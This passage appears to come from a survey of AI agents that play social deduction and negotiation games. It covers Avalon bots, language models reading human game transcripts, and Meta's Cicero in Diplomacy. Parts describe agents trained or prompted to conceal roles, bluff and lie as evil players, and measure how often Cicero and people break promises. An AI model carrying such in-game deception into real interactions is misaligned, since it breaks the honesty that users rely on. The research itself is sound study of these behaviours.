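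The agent improved with each cycle. Xu and colleagues tested it in 100-game matches against its own final version, and its win rate rose from 54% to 73% as the evil team and from 18% to 27% as the good team. An agent limited to 13 kinds of statement that the researchers had chosen in advance won 66% as evil and 21% as good against the same opponent. The gaps between the two agents are small compared with the variation in the results, so they are weak evidence that the longer list helped.

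The number of possible sentences is therefore not a decisive obstacle, but it still causes problems because any short list leaves things out. Xu and colleagues warn that an agent can master its list and still lose to an opponent who says something that isn't on it. Grouping sentences also discards their exact wording, which can matter a great deal to Merlin. "That team has an evil player" and "I'm not sure about that team" may belong in the same group, but only the first is likely to get him caught.

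Search also requires knowing what each move does. The rules specify this for a vote, where three approvals send the group on the mission. But they don't specify the effect of saying "B is lying", which depends on how the listeners interpret it and whether they believe it.

Words get their meaning from human convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lewis's Theory of Languages as Conventions* describes the philosopher David Lewis's view that a language matches sentences with meanings, and that a community adopts one such matching to solve a coordination problem. The choice is arbitrary, like the choice to drive on the right, because a different matching would have worked just as well. A program therefore cannot work out what "lying" means from the rules of Avalon alone, however long it calculates.

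The premise requires only that the meanings of words come from somewhere other than the rules of the game. That is true even if Lewis is wrong and, as Noam Chomsky and Donald Davidson argue, convention sheds no light on language (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Convention*, 2007). An agent therefore has to get its language from people or invent one.

### Learning to talk without people

Agents that play together can invent a language, but people usually can't understand it. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, studied pairs of agents that had to exchange information to complete a task. Most of the languages the agents invented led to almost perfect scores, but people could not interpret them.

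Two agents may not even end up with the same language. In *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, Harding Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019) trained pairs of agents, then had each agent play both parts of the game. Their success rate fell to 10%, the same as guessing, because each agent had developed a way of speaking that its partner understood but it did not. A common language appeared once the group had enough members, but it was still one the agents had invented.

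The same problem affects conventions that don't involve words. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, trained groups of ten agents to move through a simulated road network. Some groups learned to keep to one side of the road and some to the other. The agents did well with their training partners and badly with agents from a group that had chosen the other side. Self-play avoids this problem in chess and two-player poker, where an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent.

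A small amount of data from the people an agent will play with can solve much of the problem. Lerer and Peysakhovich gave their agents a few examples of behavior from the group they were about to join. There were too few examples to learn a good strategy by imitation alone, but they made self-play much more likely to settle on that group's convention.

The examples work best if they come before the practice. *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) tested this in a small game with ten words for ten types of object. Agents that learned four words from examples and then practised together found sensible uses for the other six. Agents that practised first had to unlearn parts of their invented language when they saw the examples. They ended up with several words for the same type and could no longer complete the task.

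Pretrained language models have taken this approach much further. They learn the conventions of English and other languages from enormous amounts of human text, which Lowe and colleagues did not use in their experiments. Self-play still does not discover English, but an agent built on one of these models doesn't need it to.

Further training can still damage the language an agent starts with. Lowe and colleagues' agents played a game in which they described pictures in English. Their English usually got worse after a round of self-play and recovered when they trained on human examples again. In some training runs, agents for Among Us also drifted out of English.

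Agents that speak fluently do not necessarily play well. Lowe and colleagues describe an earlier negotiation experiment in which models that imitated people sounded human but bargained badly until they also practised against each other. Xu and colleagues note that language models pick up predictable habits from their training text, even in rock-paper-scissors, and that opponents can exploit them.

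An agent that practises talking also has to find out which of its sentences helped, and the result of a game is weak evidence about any one of them. If a sentence raises the chance of winning from 48% to 49%, a researcher would need about 39,000 games with it and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Agents that start without a language can also get stuck in the babbling equilibrium, as Lowe and colleagues explain.

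But votes and proposals raise the same difficulty, and DeepRole dealt with it. CFR compares different moves from the same position, and the value networks estimate the players' chances without playing to the end of the game. Deep Wolf's network does the same for sentences. The premise therefore describes a difficulty that can be large but can be overcome. The estimates are only as good as the simulated listeners used to produce them, and copies of an agent may not react to a sentence as people would.

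The last premise is that the meaning of a statement depends partly on what the speaker leaves unsaid. West and Fendt contrast "I hate this pick" with "I'm not sure what I think about this pick", which only hints at disapproval. Merlin relies on such hints. They add that even an illogical opinion deserves some attention in Avalon, because the speaker might be Merlin.

Search can treat silence as one more move, much as poker programs treat a decision not to bet. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the Seer learned to keep its role secret at times while steering the discussion away from players it had cleared. Bayes' rule can also account for silence. Suppose B says nothing while the others discuss whether A is evil, and that a good player would stay silent 50% of the time and an evil one 80%. The likelihood ratio of good to evil is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63, so B's silence is evidence that B is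 evil. Those two percentages are hard to estimate because they depend on what else B could have said and on how the people at the table usually talk.

Pretrained language models thus supply the conventions that self-play could not find, and they can generate a workable list of things to say. They do not settle how a statement will affect a particular group of listeners or what it reveals about the speaker. West and Fendt argue that all communication in Avalon can reasonably be reduced to claims that some deals are more likely than others. To account for what a statement reveals, DeepRole's formula would need one more factor for each of the 60 deals, the probability that this player would have made the statement if that were the true deal. CFR provides these probabilities for votes. A language model can interpret the statement, but general text is a poor guide to how often an evil Avalon player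 would make it.

### Giving DeepRole a voice

West and Fendt gave DeepRole the ability to speak but did not address listening. Serrino and colleagues had suggested that DeepRole's belief could be used for grounding, which means tying what players say to recorded facts of the game. West and Fendt's program, Avalocution, does this without a language model. It fills about 100 sentence templates with players' names to produce more than 1,000 possible statements.

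Each template comes with a claim and a level of confidence. "This pick has no spies" requires the bot to be 90% confident that the proposed group contains only good players. "Wow, interesting pick" hints at the same thing and requires only 30%. Before each proposal and each vote, Avalocution decides at random whether a bot will speak, with a higher probability when more missions have failed. It then chooses a statement in three steps:

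1. It takes the onlooker's probabilities from DeepRole, removes the deals in which the speaking bot is evil, and rescales the rest.
2. It discards statements that don't fit the situation, that require more confidence than the bot has, or that express only what the bot already knows for certain.
3. It picks one of the remaining statements at random, favouring those that match the bot's confidence closely and add something to what it has said before.

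All the bots follow this procedure, whatever their role. Merlin talks as if he did not know who is evil, and an evil bot talks as if it were good and did not know who its partner was. It may even accuse its partner if the public record makes that partner look evil.

This protects Merlin, but it also prevents him from telling his team anything in the chat. Given the same moves, a good bot and an evil bot in the same seat would make each statement with the same probability, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a listener who knew how the program worked would learn nothing about a bot's role from its words. The words can still help a person who has not drawn the right conclusions from the votes and missions, because they pass on some of DeepRole's analysis.

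West and Fendt tested Avalocution with 30 students, who each played three games with the bots: one as an ordinary good player, one as the Assassin and one as Merlin. In a survey afterwards, 73% agreed that the bots' statements had influenced their proposals and votes, and 90% agreed that they had made the game more fun. Direct communication was recognised by 87% and indirect communication by 83%, and 87% thought a human could reasonably have said what the bots said.

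The study did not measure whether the talk changed who won, and no group played with silent bots for comparison. The students either earned course credit or knew the lead researcher, who sat with them while they played. Only one had played more than 25 games of Avalon, and some approved teams that were certain to include an evil player. Beginners had the most to gain from hearing DeepRole's analysis, so experienced players might have paid less attention to it.

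Several students said the games felt more like a logic puzzle than a social game, and 63% wanted bots that could understand what they said and reply.

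## Transcripts of human Avalon games and the models prompted to read them

DeepRole learned something about human players from their moves alone. Studying what their words add requires a record of both, which Stepputtis and colleagues made in 2023. They built a browser version of Avalon and recorded 20 games among 30 people, who played in groups of six as Merlin, Percival, two ordinary good players, Morgana and the Assassin. Players typed in turn, under a time limit, and were told to communicate only through the game's chat. Games lasted 72 minutes on average, and the longest took more than three hours.

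The transcripts contain 2,384 messages, each labeled with the speaker's method of persuasion, such as questioning, logical deduction or appealing for trust. Untruthful messages from evil players have a second label that records whether the speaker said something false, left something out or tried to manage the others' impression of him. Players also noted during the game which roles they thought the others had, so researchers can compare what players said with what they believed and with the truth.

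The evil team won 13 of the 20 games, nine of them by naming Merlin. The reported link between frequent lying and finding Merlin has a p-value of 0.015, meaning that a link at least this strong would appear 1.5% of the time if the two were unrelated. Stepputtis and colleagues report five such links, most of them about who spoke early or often, with p-values from 0.015 to 0.046. A common correction for testing five relationships at once lowers the usual threshold from 0.05 to 0.01, and none of the five meets it. Even a real link would not show that lying causes Merlin to reveal their identity. In long games, evil players have more chances to lie and more time to work out who Merlin is, and skilled players may be better at both.

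### One round of chat

In one opening round from the transcripts, the players say little that reveals their roles. Player 2, the leader, proposes a team of himself and player 3, explaining that nobody has much information yet, that he is good and that player 3 is next in line. Player 3 agrees and says he is good too. Players 4 and 5 are happy with the team. Player 6 has no opinion this early but goes along with it, and player 1 agrees because nobody knows anything yet. All six vote to approve the team, and the mission succeeds.

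With two evil players among six, there are 15 possible evil pairs, and nine of them include player 2 or player 3. Neither the successful mission nor the two claims to be good rule out any of the nine.

Player 1's remark isn't true, since only the two ordinary good players know nothing about the others. The remaining four have reasons to sound just as ignorant, so a reader can't tell whether player 1 is pretending.

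The vote was unanimous, so Merlin approved the team too. If player 2 or player 3 was evil, he did so knowing the team was bad, perhaps to avoid attention. A reader who thinks Merlin would rarely do this has reason to trust the pair slightly more. Most of the evidence comes later, when someone who trusted player 3 in the first round turns against him in the third. The reader has to remember the first round to notice the change.

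### Chat, moves and both

Stepputtis and colleagues gave the transcripts to three language models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2. The models had to label each player as good, evil or Merlin, as an outside observer who had seen no role cards. The models read the chat alone, the moves alone or both. For the moves, the researchers wrote out who went on each mission, how everyone voted and whether the mission succeeded.

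The table shows the F1 scores for identifying evil players when the models read the whole history of a game. An F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is lower when a model misses evil players or accuses good ones.

| Reader | Chat only | Moves only | Chat and moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Llama 2 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Human readers | – | – | 0.72 |

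Random guessing scored 0.34. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the chat helped GPT-4 a good deal and the moves did not. Adding the moves to the chat raised its score by only 0.03.

The comparison is less clean than it looks because players talk about their moves, so the information in the official record remains in the transcript even when the record is removed. In the opening round above, a reader with only the chat would still know which team player 2 proposed and that everyone meant to approve it.

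GPT-4's score from the moves also depends on how well it interprets a voting record. When DeepRole was given only the moves of human games, the probability it assigned to the true evil pair rose steadily. Those were different games, with five players, but the moves here were probably informative too, and a model better at interpreting them might have inferred more than GPT-4 did.

The sample is also small. The researchers tested the models and the human readers on six games, picked to include three wins for each team. These games have 12 evil players in total. If a reader names 12 suspects, each additional correct one raises the F1 score by about 0.08. The 0.03 gap between GPT-4's scores with and without the moves is therefore equivalent to less than one more correct suspect, and the gap between GPT-4 and the human readers to about two. The researchers ran each model ten times, which reduces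 the effect of its randomness but doesn't enlarge the sample of games.

The pattern was different for Merlin. GPT-4's F1 score for identifying him was 0.20 from the chat, 0.31 from the moves and 0.27 from both. When the researchers told GPT-4 who the evil players were and asked for a final guess at Merlin, its success rate was equivalent to one game in six from the chat, two in six from the moves and none from both. The evil players themselves had found him in three of the six. The sample is tiny, but the results fit the idea that Merlin hides his role more carefully in what he says than in how he votes.

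Xu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CSP4SDG*, took a different approach to the same transcripts. They used a language model only to translate the game into a list of constraints, and left the reasoning to a conventional program. The program considers every possible deal of the roles and works in three steps:

1. It discards any deal that the mission results rule out.
2. It multiplies the score of a deal by a large number for every definite claim in the chat that would be true in that deal, such as "I am Percival" or "X is evil".
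3. It raises the score slightly for each hint, vote or proposal that fits the deal, then rescales all the scores into probabilities.

Xu and colleagues measured the average probability that the program assigned to each player's exact role, which is harder than telling good from evil. For an outside observer, the average was 0.28 with mission results alone, 0.33 with the definite claims added, and 0.34 with hints, votes and proposals added as well. They put chance at 0.27, although dealing the six role cards at random would match a player's true role only 2/9 of the time (0.22).

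On this measure, the chat added more than the votes did, but neither added much. The program gives a claim the same weight whoever makes it and doesn't consider the speaker's motives. This hurt its results less than it could have, partly because they exclude the few games in which good players lied about their roles. A program that considered motives might learn more from the same chat.

Language models that read the transcripts without the program did worse than chance. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller models all scored between 0.14 and 0.16, so they were often confidently wrong, or bad at expressing their beliefs as probabilities. Giving them the program's answers raised their scores only to 0.19, well below what they would have scored by copying those answers.

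### From reading to playing

Players also have to act on what they have read. *AVALONBENCH* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023) tested this by putting GPT-3.5 into five-player games with simple rule-based bots, which chose their moves using only mission results. A bot on the good side used the fail cards to rule out pairs who could not be the two evil players, then backed the team most likely to have no evil players. In games with discussion, a language model that was given each bot's role wrote the bots' speeches, but the discussion did not affect the bots' moves.

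| Player | Wins as ordinary good player | Correct judgements of who is good or evil | Wins as Assassin | Assassin's guess at Merlin is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based bot | 38.2% | 71.8% | 61.8% | 33.3% |
| GPT-3.5 without discussion | 11.1% | 60.7% | 26.7% | 8.0% |
| GPT-3.5 with discussion | 22.2% | 76.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The bots ignored the chat, so GPT-3.5 could not persuade them. Discussion could help it only through what it heard or by affecting its own thinking, which makes this a rare test of listening separately from persuasion. When GPT-3.5 was a good player and there was no discussion, its judgements of the other players were hardly more accurate than calling everyone good, which would score 60%. With discussion, its judgements were more accurate than the bot's, but it still won much less often than the bot did. Light and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 could work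 out who was who but couldn't use this to make sensible proposals and votes.

As the Assassin, GPT-3.5 gained even more from discussion. All its wins with discussion came from naming Merlin, and none came from making three missions fail. Light and colleagues suspect that the model writing Merlin's lines gave him away. Language models of that period did make careless statements. In one game, the Assassin recommended a good player for his devotion to the evil cause, and that player said he was good. When GPT-3.5 played all five roles, the evil team won 83.3% of 60 games.

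Each of GPT-3.5's results in the table comes from only about 30 games, so the smaller differences could be luck. The jump from 8.0% to 66.7% in finding Merlin is too large to be luck, but it measures how much a listener can learn from a speaker who is bad at keeping secrets.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation on the Fly*, found almost no benefit from discussion when GPT-4 played all the roles in a seven-player game. The good team won the missions in 15 of 30 games with discussion and 14 of 30 without. Good leaders chose a successful team 64.0% of the time with discussion and 69.3% without. Evil players had to play fail on every mission, so mission results revealed more than in ordinary Avalon and discussion had less to add.

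The players also made many mistakes in the chat. They relied on the latest round, forgot earlier ones and unintentionally contradicted the record. In the fifth round of one game, a player said that player 6 hadn't been on a mission recently, even though another player had just pointed out that player 6 was on the previous one.

Shi and colleagues got a larger improvement from grounding. Before choosing a team, the leader received a list of the facts so far and wrote a short computer program to work out who was probably good. Leaders then chose a successful team 83.0% of the time. The good team won 19 of 30 games, only four more than with ordinary discussion, but the better choice of teams suggests that GPT-4 had lacked reliable facts more than it lacked conversation.

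### Drafting and revising

Wang and colleagues' method of drafting and rewriting each speech is called ReCon, short for Recursive Contemplation. They designed it for six-player Avalon, and later researchers used it as an opponent for their own agents. It uses a series of prompts and requires no training. The model first guesses the other players' roles from the discussion and mission results, marks each guess as certain or unknown, and saves the guesses to update on its next turn. It then reasons privately about the situation and drafts a speech. After considering how the other players would react, it revises both its private reasoning and the speech.

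In the main test, the good team used ReCon against an evil team of GPT-3.5 models using chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before it answers. GPT-3.5 wrote ReCon's drafts and GPT-4 revised them. The table compares ReCon with two variants and plain chain-of-thought prompting.

| Good team's method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| ReCon | 83.3% |
| ReCon, told to speak like a human player | 77.8% |
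| ReCon, told to think and speak like a human player | 70.0% |
| Chain of thought with GPT-4 | 40.0% |
| Chain of thought with GPT-3.5 | 15.0% |

Using GPT-4 throughout, without ReCon, gave less than half of ReCon's success rate, so the stronger model doesn't explain the whole improvement. When Wang and colleagues removed any one part of ReCon, the success rate fell. The initial guesses about roles and the second-order reasoning were especially important for good players, but for evil players, revision mattered more.

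Much of the 83.3% came from using a method that the opponents lacked. When both teams used ReCon, the evil team won 70.6% of the games, compared with 85.0% when both used plain chain of thought. ReCon therefore seems to help good players more than evil ones, although the evil team still won most of the games. Wang and colleagues report that the good team won 19.4% when both used ReCon. The two teams' shares add up to only 90%, so the exact size of the shift is uncertain.

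These win rates also don't separate better speeches from better moves, because a model that has thought harder about the others' roles can choose better teams as well. Wang and colleagues judged the speeches more directly by having GPT-4 compare more than 2,300 responses, though for most qualities it looked at the private thoughts as well. It preferred ReCon to chain of thought on all six qualities, including concealment, logic and persuasiveness, but it may have favoured text that GPT-4 had revised. ReCon's advantage in persuasiveness was smaller than the researchers expected. They attributed this to the private thinking, which made speeches shorter and removed rousing calls to unite against evil.

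Models using ReCon still made reasoning errors. In one game, a model was playing Percival when one of its two candidates for Merlin proposed a team that included the other. Wang and colleagues point out that an expert would immediately know which was which, because Merlin would not choose Morgana for a mission. The model missed this, although it could have worked it out from the team proposal alone, without any discussion.

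### Jargon and personal style

The players in the Stepputtis transcripts explained themselves in fairly plain English, but regular players often use jargon. For *InMind*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded 30 six-player games among experienced Avalon players, who spoke Mandarin over voice chat for at most 30 seconds per turn. Their speech is full of terms like *tiao pai*, which means claiming to be Percival, and *dui tiao*, which means making a rival claim to a role that someone else has claimed. To "take the knife" is to draw the Assassin's guess away from Merlin. A reader who translates these phrases word for word will miss what the player has done.

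Merlin was somewhat better hidden in these games. The evil team identified him in nine of the 22 games in which it tried (41%), compared with nine of 16 (56%) in the Stepputtis games.

Li and colleagues tested whether a model could learn how one particular person thinks. This matters because the same sentence can be strong evidence from a cautious player and weak evidence from someone who accuses everybody. They followed one man through all 30 games. He watched five from another player's position and commented on them, and he played in the other 25. He wrote down his reasoning after every round and a reflection after every game. Each of 11 language models read his comments on the games he had watched, wrote a profile of his reasoning style and then used the profile in tests on the games he had played.

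The models could barely recognise the man they were asked to pick out from six anonymous players. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, was right 24.0% of the time and GPT-4o 16.0%, while guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. Over 25 games, DeepSeek-R1's lead over guessing amounts to about two games. Most of the other models seemed to rely on similar wording rather than similar ways of thinking.

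The models did better at following the player's reasoning during a game. Li and colleagues hid the player numbers in his notes, so that "I suspect player 2" became "I suspect player [blank]", and asked the models to fill them in. DeepSeek-R1 filled in 50.3% correctly and GPT-4o 44.0%. Seeing his notes from the previous round changed no model's accuracy by more than 3.5 percentage points, and slightly lowered it for more than half of them. A person would expect those notes to help, since suspicions usually carry over from one round to the next.

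Models and people differed most clearly in reading his reflections after the game. These often sum up several rounds in one remark, for example that a certain player never voiced any doubt and was probably hiding something. To fill in that player's number, a reader has to notice who expressed no doubt for much of the game. The models did well when they could also see his notes from each round, but much worse without them. Three human experts were accurate with or without the notes, so the transcript contained enough information to identify the players, which the models failed to find. However, the models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and the test covered only one man's way of thinking.

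### Reading ability in 2026

Newer models are much better at reading other models' talk. It is less clear how well the best of them read human players, because the most recent study to use the Stepputtis transcripts tested only a small model on them.

In that study, Saad and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on their synthetic games. They first trained it to imitate worked analyses of who was evil and why, then used reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scoring answers more frequent. They tested it on all 20 human games, from the position of an ordinary good player who has to find two evil players among the other five.

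Averaged over every round, the untrained model's F1 score for identifying evil players was 0.43 or 0.46, depending on the prompt. Naming two of the five players at random would score 0.40. Versions trained in different ways on artificial conversations scored between 0.53 and 0.60, so the training helped with human conversations too. It did not reliably improve the final verdict, however. The untrained model ended by naming exactly the right pair in 20% or 40% of games, and the trained versions did so in 20% to 47%. These results aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's 0.58 or the human readers' 0.72, which came from only six of the games and from readers who held no role card.

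Saad and colleagues tested the leading models of 2026 on 25 synthetic games. Random guessing would find the right pair in about four of them. Claude Opus 5.5 found it in 18 games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 12. The best trained version of the small Qwen model also found it in 18.

Synthetic conversations are probably easier to read than human ones, because the models that wrote them knew each speaker's role and followed assigned tactics, some of which were reserved for evil players. The Qwen version that named the right pair in 72% of the synthetic games did so in only 35% of the human ones. Part of that drop comes from having five suspects instead of four, but the leading models might also do worse with human players.

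The synthetic games also give an estimate of how much of the evidence comes from conversation. Mission results alone prove which two players are evil in only 12 of the 250 games in the full collection, while the worked analyses, which also use the conversation, name the right pair in 233. Saad and colleagues conclude that the conversation supplies most of the evidence. The comparison exaggerates the conversation's share, because mission results can make a pair likely without proving it, and the simulated votes and proposals also depended on the players' roles. A judge that knew the true roles also helped choose which analyses to keep.

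In larger tests, *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning also made Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek models better at inferring who was on which team from public Avalon transcripts. Training the models on the results of whole games was less reliable, because winning depends on several skills and a gain in one is easy to miss.

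Even modest models now vote much better than chance in live Werewolf games between models. *SocialGym* (2026) measured how often good players voted for a living werewolf. GPT-5-mini did so 77% of the time, compared with 39% for random voting. Its rate was already 73% on the first day, when players have almost no voting record to go on, so most of that early success must have come from the conversation or from information that special roles had learned at night. But the werewolves were also language models, which may be easier to catch than people.

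A model can also win often despite reading the conversation poorly. *QUACK* (2026) studies a game like Among Us, in which Geese are the good team and Ducks the evil one, and traces each accusation back to its evidence. GPT-5.5 won 81.1% of its games as a Goose, more than any other model in the study. Of its accusations, 45.1% were based on something it had seen, 42.8% on what other players had told it, and 12.1% on no evidence. Of its claims about where players had been, 16.4% were false, although as a Goose it had no reason to lie.

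## Cicero: tying messages to planned moves in Diplomacy

Most of the language models in the Avalon experiments relied only on a prompt to keep their words consistent with their moves. Cicero, an agent that Meta built in 2022, links the two more firmly. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how Cicero first chooses the moves it will make and the moves it will seek from its listener, then writes a message to match.

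In Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power on the eve of the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres on a map. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit written orders at the same time. A unit can move, hold its position or support another unit, including another player's. Evenly matched units usually block each other, so a player generally needs somebody else's support to advance, but the rules don't require anyone to keep a promise.

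Diplomacy players know from the start that the other six are rivals, so there are no secret teams to uncover. They also talk in private, whereas Avalon players usually talk in front of the whole table. Most importantly for Cicero, players can soon check whether a promise was kept. If Austria promises to support Italy's move into Bulgaria, Italy sees at the end of the turn whether it did. In Avalon, players may be unable to check someone's claim to be good until the game is over.

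### Predicting moves from the board and the chat

Meta trained Cicero on games people had played on webDiplomacy.net. The archive included 40,408 games with chat, which contained about 12.9 million messages. A language model learned from these games to predict every player's orders from the board, the recent moves and one player's conversations.

On its own, this imitation of human play is easy to fool. In an example from the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the model is playing England and gives a 94% chance that it will ship an army to Norway. Russia, which would much prefer Belgium, writes, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England has not agreed to this, but the model now gives Belgium an 85% chance. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the model learned to treat such thanks as a sign of where the army will go because people rarely send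 them without a real agreement.

### Planning that stays close to human play

Cicero therefore checks the imitation model's predictions against each player's interests. Its planning algorithm, piKL, assumes that player i chooses a strategy πᵢ, meaning a probability for each possible set of orders, to maximise

uᵢ(π) − λ × D_KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here uᵢ(π) is the player's expected score, given everyone's strategies, and τᵢ is the imitation model's prediction for that player. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the strategy departs from the prediction, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If the other players' strategies stay fixed, the best strategy gives each option a probability proportional to τᵢ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the expected score from option a.

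Suppose, with invented figures, that England has promised to retreat. The imitation model gives a 90% chance of a retreat and a 10% chance of an attack, but England can expect 20% of the final score if it attacks and only 15% if it retreats. With λ at 0.3, piKL puts the chance of a retreat at 88%. With λ at 0.03 it falls to 63%, and at 0.001 it is practically zero. Because it is unclear how closely a particular opponent will follow the human pattern, Cicero mixes six values of λ from this range, scaled to suit the position. Cicero rates a promise as less likely to be kept when the speaker has more to gain by breaking it, and it has no separate lie detector.

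The expected scores come from a value network that Meta trained through self-play without chat, with a penalty for straying from human play. Meta needed the penalty because agents trained purely by self-play had done badly in no-chat Diplomacy games with several humans, whose conventions they didn't share.

Because conversations are private, Cicero runs its planning separately for each of the other six players, using only the messages it has exchanged with that player. It then combines the six predictions and chooses the orders that do best against them, slightly preferring orders that fit what it has said.

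Bakhtin and colleagues show how England's reply can change Cicero's plan after Cicero, playing France, offers to end their fight. If England agrees to leave the English Channel as long as France's fleet also withdraws, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will leave. It pulls its fleet back and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England says it can't trust France, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance of an attack, so it attacks Edinburgh with its fleet and keeps its armies where they are. If England agrees but also asks France to move its armies out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but leaves the armies in place, because moving them would expose it too much.

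### From a plan to a message

Bakhtin and colleagues call the link between Cicero's plan and its messages an intent. A message's intent is the set of moves that its sender and recipient would most likely make, in the current turn and the next few, if they said nothing more.

To learn to write messages from intents, the language model needed examples of messages paired with intents, but the archive contained only messages and final orders. The final orders are a poor guide to the intent behind a message, since the sender may have lied or changed plans later in the turn. Meta dealt with lies by removing the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive, judged partly by how likely someone was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". A model trained on the remaining turns then predicted the orders for each message as if the conversation had ended there and both players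 had confirmed their orders. On 194 messages that the researchers had labelled by hand, the predictions included the right orders 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

During a game, Cicero's half of the intent is whatever it currently plans to do. This makes it largely honest when it writes, although it recalculates the plan after every message and may end up doing something else. For the recipient's half, Cicero picks the move that helps it most, choosing only from moves that the recipient might plausibly make and that a person might propose at that point in the conversation. If Cicero is playing Italy and the intent has Austria supporting Italy's move into Bulgaria, the language model might write a request for that support.

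Two expert players, both members of the research team, rated messages for 126 situations without knowing which version of the model had written them. With intents, 93% of the messages were consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83% for a model given the board but no intent and 76% for one given only the conversation. The experts rated 37% of the messages written with intents as notably high quality, compared with 21% of those written from the conversation alone.

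Cicero then filters out bad messages. Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense and contradictions, and together they rejected 53% of the messages in its league games. Another filter removes messages that don't fit the intent. Because an honest message could warn a neighbour about a coming attack, a third filter repeats the planning as if each of eight candidate messages had been sent. It estimates how well Cicero's orders would do against the recipient's new strategy and, if the estimates differ enough, discards the three worst messages.

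### Forty games against people

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five minutes of negotiation per turn. The other players did not know they were playing against an AI. Cicero averaged 25.8% of the available score, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked second among the 19 participants who played at least five games, and tenth among all 83, several of whom played only one or two.

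Cicero sent 5,277 messages, and no message during the games suggested that anyone had recognised it as a machine. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes contradicted its own plans or misdescribed the board, and they suspect that time pressure helped to hide these errors.

### Whether the talk won the games

Cicero's league results cannot separate good negotiation from good moves, because no silent version played there for comparison. Meta did make this comparison in simulated games, where one agent played against six copies of another. The table shows the single agent's average score; an equal share would be 14.3%. The imitation agents copy human play and human messages without planning.

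| Single agent | Against six imitation agents | Against six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero without intents or filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Cicero sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Cicero reading messages but sending none | 13.7% | – |
| Cicero neither reading nor sending messages | 10.8% | 10.5% |

Against imitation agents, talking more than doubled Cicero's score, but the content of the messages hardly mattered. Removing the intents and filters, which had made the messages more sensible, did not lower the score. According to the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the imitation agents had learned that players who exchange many friendly messages tend to treat each other well, so they treated any player who sent many messages well. Extra messages made little difference against other Ciceros, which check promises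 against interests, but a Cicero that could not chat still lost almost four percentage points.

The supplement also measures coordination in the league games by counting how often one player supported another's move and that other player made the move. Cicero's final orders produced 2.6 such cases per game. The orders it had planned before each turn's conversation would have produced 2.1, and those of Diplodocus, Meta's agent for silent Diplomacy, 1.6. Talking therefore helped Cicero coordinate, but human players did so more often, with 3.5 cases per game. The comparison may understate the effect of talking, because it changes only Cicero's orders and keeps the other players' moves, which Cicero's messages may already have influenced.

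Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested the role of conversation more directly. They ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, three that could send messages and four that were silent. The three wrote normally in a third of the games, sent only messages about game actions in another third, and sent random messages from old games in the rest. The best kind of communication gained a player an estimated 0.2 more supply centres than random messages did, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 0.9. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8 centres.

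This is good evidence that the content of Cicero's messages mattered little to other Ciceros, but weaker evidence about people. The baseline was random messages rather than silence, and Cicero tends to discount the messages it receives. An effect of 0.9 centres would also be substantial, since players average fewer than five.

Wongkamjan and colleagues then arranged 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero. Cicero won 20 of them. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had an equal chance. Cicero also averaged more supply centres than the humans did with each of the seven powers.

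To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked people to enter their planned orders before each round of talks. They counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient carried it out and had not already planned to, and a commitment as broken if the player did not make the promised move. They trained a parser to convert messages into moves so that a program could compare them with the orders.

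| Sender and recipient | Suggestions that persuaded | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Human to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to human | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

People were about twice as good as Cicero at persuading other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins through strategy and has not mastered communication. But they had told the players that a machine was taking part, and most players could identify it fairly reliably by the end of a game. Some of Cicero's suggestions may have failed because people distrusted the sender. Cicero's design may also lower its persuasion score, because it proposes moves that the recipient is already likely to make, and a move the recipient had already planned doesn't count as persuasion.

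The figures for broken commitments are less reliable. When experts checked a sample, only about half of the messages the program had flagged were deceptive. The program also missed false offers of alliance, because they don't mention a specific move.

People were poor judges of Cicero's honesty. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people, although Cicero appears to have broken its word less often than people did. By their own account, they also lied to Cicero more, in about 5% of their messages to it compared with 2% of their messages to each other.

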